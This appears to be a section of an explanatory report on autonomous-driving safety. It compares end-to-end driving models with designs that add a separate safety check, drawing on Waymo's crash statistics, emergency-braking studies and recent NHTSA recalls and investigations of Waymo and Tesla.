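Wayve, a British company, makes a similar case. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, wrote that the belief in end-to-end AI had been "deeply contrarian", according to Auto Express. Wayve's president, Erez Dagan, contrasted the approach with systems that first build a full description of the surroundings and then add another layer to make decisions. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* says that Wayve has deployed in hundreds of cities without high-definition maps, which is evidence of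 flexibility but doesn't show how often the system fails.

These arguments are about choosing better actions in ordinary and unusual traffic. They aren't reasons to leave out a check, since the network can still learn about puddles when a separate component blocks dangerous paths. Both companies disclose much less about checks than about learning. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, credits Wayve with a "safety-by-design architecture" but doesn't explain the term. The best public description of a Tesla safety component comes from an investigation by NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, which refers to a "degradation detection system" that should recognise poor visibility and alert the driver.

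### Where the developers agree

| Developer | What proposes the path | What can overrule it | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Jointly trained model with readable objects and maps | Validation layer, partly learned | Checked end-to-end |
| NVIDIA | End-to-end model and classical stack in parallel | Arbiter that picks one path | Checked end-to-end, with a separated design in reserve |
| Mobileye | Planner that uses redundant sensing subsystems | Coded safety rules; the guardian checks sensing | Separated |
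| Tesla | One network from sensors to controls | The driver, in supervised cars | End-to-end, on what Tesla has disclosed |
| Wayve | One large network | Not described | End-to-end, on what Wayve has disclosed |

None of the five still favours long chains of small, hand-connected modules. Even Mobileye uses a single network to find all the objects in images from every camera. Developers still disagree about whether a separate system should check the result. Waymo and NVIDIA, whose driving models are end-to-end, both say it should. At the Japanese summit, Yuji Fujita of the consultancy PwC described a hybrid as the mainstream approach, with learned models judging the situation and rules enforcing safety limits. But 日経ビジネス電子版 Special also reports on Turing, a Japanese company that uses one model for everything from camera images to control.

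Every company's argument favours the product it sells. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar, and TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* reports that its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues full autonomy requires these sensors. In *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025), a Waymo spokesperson says the December post was meant to show how the company's technology differs from competitors'. Tesla has millions of camera-based cars that it can improve with software. Mobileye sells the modular approach. NVIDIA sells the computers that run two stacks at once and also joined a funding round for Wayve, so it has a financial interest in both approaches. The companies' arguments may still be right, but their number and confidence are little evidence that they are.

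### Emergency braking as a check on human drivers

The clearest road evidence for a separate hazard detector comes from cars that people drive. Automatic emergency braking uses radar or cameras to predict a collision, and brakes if the driver doesn't. It acts as a safety filter on the driver, who takes the place of the policy.

In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, used police-reported crashes in 22 states from 2010 to 2014 to compare cars that had the system with cars of the same models whose buyers had not ordered it. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50 per cent less often. A warning alone reduced these crashes by 27 per cent, so much of the benefit came from letting the system act on what it detected. The study's design is strong because the cars were so alike, except that buyers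 who pay for a safety option may drive more carefully.

In 2022, Cicchino found that systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with them by about 27 per cent on average. But she found no evidence of a benefit in the dark without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning.

False alarms are harder to measure, because a car that brakes for nothing usually leaves no crash report. In the 2017 study, cars with automatic braking were 20 per cent more likely to be struck from behind. Some of the struck cars may have braked needlessly, and others may have braked hard for a real hazard. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead. That is about one complaint for every 6,000 cars, but most drivers probably never report a brief false alarm.

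The halving of rear-end crashes doesn't directly show how well a check on a learned policy would work. People often hit the car in front because they are looking away, which doesn't affect a radar, so the driver and the detector fail for different reasons. A learned policy and a learned check that use the same cameras may both fail in the same glare or fog, so the check could prevent a much smaller share of the crashes.

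### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison between its cars' crashes and those of human drivers. The latest edition covers about 271 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. For each type of crash, the company estimates how many an average human driver would have had over the same distance in those areas. It counts every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault.

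| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Implied human figure | Implied Waymo figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |

The last two columns are derived from the published reductions. With only three serious crashes, chance could have made the result look better or worse than it is. If the human figure is exactly right, the true reduction probably lies between about 85 and 99 per cent, which is a large improvement even at the low end. In September, Waymo (2026) also reported 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists.

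The main uncertainty is the human benchmark. An earlier edition of Waymo's analysis used human crash rates for surface streets, and a fair comparison has to match the roads and places where the robotaxis drive. Minor human crashes often go unreported, so the figures for serious crashes and airbag deployments are more reliable than a count of all crashes. Waymo chose the methods and did the analysis itself, but it publishes the data and methodology for others to check.

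This record can't support conclusions about deaths. At the human rate of about one death per 100 million miles, we would expect only about three over the same distance. The total is close to the 275 million miles that Jackson and colleagues gave for a test of road deaths, but their calculation assumed that the software never changed. Waymo's outer training loop repeatedly produces new versions for release, so many versions drove these miles, perhaps with more than one architecture.

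The record is good evidence that a checked end-to-end design can be much safer than average human driving. But the crash figures alone don't show how much of that safety comes from the check, because they don't include how many collisions, if any, the validation layer prevented.

### Recalls and investigations

US regulators have acted on both Waymo's and Tesla's software. A recall here usually means a software update, and an open investigation is not a finding that a defect exists. These were the main actions from October 2025 to November 2026:

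| Company | Date | Subject | Vehicles | Type of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | October 2025 | Traffic violations | 2,882,566 | Investigation |
| Tesla | March 2026 | Driving in poor visibility | 3.2 million | Engineering analysis |
| Tesla | September 2026 | Safety certification of the Cybercab | 1,000 | Audit |
| Tesla | October 2026 | Speeding in school zones | 1,000 | Review of a petition |
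| Waymo | November 2026 | Passing stopped school buses | 2,895 | Query about an earlier recall |
| Waymo | November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Recall |
| Waymo | November 2026 | Police hand signals | 4,488 | Recall |

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two recalls cover Waymo's whole fleet. The first followed cases in which robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. California had already barred the robotaxis from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports no collisions or injuries from these events, and no finished remedy. *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News) describes an earlier recall over cars that drove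 past ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones.

The second recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. This suggests that the car no longer followed the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, although the hazard was still there. The Uber system also lost information it needed when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

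In its school-bus query, NHTSA is checking whether Waymo's software fix worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's cars had passed buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 and said it had installed the corrected software by 17 November. Most of the reported incidents happened after that date.

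The validation layer is supposed to check paths against traffic laws, but it did not stop the cars from illegally passing stopped school buses. Either it lacked a suitable rule, received the wrong information about the bus, or evaluated the path incorrectly. The public reports don't show which. A check for imminent collisions might not have helped either, because there may have been nothing in the car's path.

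Waymo's crash statistics include few such failures, because a car that passes a school bus when no child is crossing commits a traffic violation but doesn't crash. In a more serious case in January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating it.

Two of Tesla's four cases concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers and brakes while a driver supervises. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers violations such as driving through red lights. EVMagz reported that the count had risen from about 50 to 80, including 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four media accounts. Some of the original cases came from one intersection in Maryland.

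The visibility investigation is closer to the question of hazard detection, because NHTSA is assessing whether FSD can recognise that its view has deteriorated and warn the driver early enough to respond. Transport Topics reports the concern that FSD fails to do so. NHTSA began the investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA must upgrade an investigation before it can seek a recall, as Chakraborty (2026) explains in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that a Tesla update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

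When the fallback is a human driver, the warning has to come early. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who takes two seconds to respond travels 60 metres before braking, and then needs another 60 metres to stop at 7.5 metres per second squared. The warning therefore has to come while at least 120 metres of road is still visible. A detector that triggered only when the cameras were nearly blind would be too late to help, even if it were perfectly accurate.

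Tesla's newer cases concern cars without a supervising driver. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) examines how Tesla certified a car without a permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition that includes three links to video footage, and it lists no crashes. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

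### Why the records don't isolate the architecture

Waymo's crash reductions and Tesla's investigations can't show that a separate check works, because the two companies differ in too many other ways. Waymo combines cameras with lidar, radar and detailed maps, so a crash in fog might reflect what the car could measure rather than how its software separated hazard detection from action selection. Waymo's record also comes from five areas that it chose and mapped, while people use FSD wherever they drive.

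Supervision makes the comparison harder still, because a supervised car's crash rate measures the software and the driver together. Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its human driver catches 99 per cent of them. Another makes one every million miles and has no driver to catch it. If every uncaught mistake leads to a crash, both crash once per million miles, although the first system makes mistakes 100 times as often.

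The companies also report differently. Senator Markey's office warned in a letter that Tesla receives no automatic data if a crash destroys the car's communication equipment, so its figures may miss some of the worst crashes. Tesla also obtained two extensions for handing over data in the traffic-violation case, which moved the deadline from 19 January to 9 March 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time* (2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson identified further deaths in federal records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026), but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. A report that the software was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash.

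### A comparison that would isolate it

A fair test would use one type of car, with the same sensors, maps, routes and level of supervision. The developer would randomly assign cars to run the end-to-end model with or without its separate check. A third group could run a separated design. The developer would count crashes, violations and needless stops the same way in every group. Cicchino's emergency-braking study came close to this by comparing cars of the same model.

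At Waymo's rate of about 78 airbag crashes in 271 million miles, each group would need to drive about 170 million miles for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one design halves the rate. For serious-injury crashes, each group would need more than 4 billion miles. Switching off a working check on public roads would also be hard to justify, so this version of the test is more realistic in simulation or on closed tracks.

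Companies that already run a check could learn much of the same from their logs. Each time Waymo's validation layer rejects a path, or NVIDIA's arbiter chooses the classical one, the car could record both the rejected path and the one it followed. Engineers could then run the rejected paths in a closed-loop simulation to estimate how often they would have ended in a crash and how often the intervention was unnecessary. To find the check's misses, they would also have to examine the crashes and violations in which it approved the path. If the companies published these counts with the miles driven, outsiders could estimate the value of the check directly instead of inferring it from the safety record of the whole car.
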